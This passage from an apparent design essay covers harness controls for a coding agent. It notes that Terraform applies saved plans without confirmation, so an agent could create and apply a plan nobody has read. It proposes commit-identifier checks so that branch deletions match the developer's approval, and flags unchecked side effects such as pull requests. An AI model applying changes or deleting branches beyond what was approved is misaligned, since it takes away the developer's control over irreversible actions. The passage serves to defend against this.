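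Terraform applies a saved plan without asking for confirmation because it treats supplying the file as approval, according to HashiCorp's *terraform apply command*. That is reasonable if a person has read the plan before supplying it, but an agent that can run both the plan and apply commands could create and apply a plan that nobody has read. The harness therefore has to stop the agent from applying a plan until the developer has approved it.

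The same approach would work for branches. The harness could save each approved branch's name and the identifier of its latest commit, which changes whenever somebody adds work. Before deleting a branch, it would check that the identifier is still the same. Git can run this check as part of the deletion, so that the server rejects it if the branch has changed.

In the earlier example, over the weekend between the developer's approval and the deletion, colleagues merged two more branches and added work to one of the 14. The harness would delete the 13 unchanged branches, leave the one with new work, and put the two newly merged branches on a new list for her to approve.

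The identifier covers only what is in the branch. If a colleague opens a pull request for one of the 13 branches on Sunday, no commit changes, and the deletion would close the pull request even though the developer's list showed none. The harness would have to recheck every side effect it had shown her and stop if any had changed.
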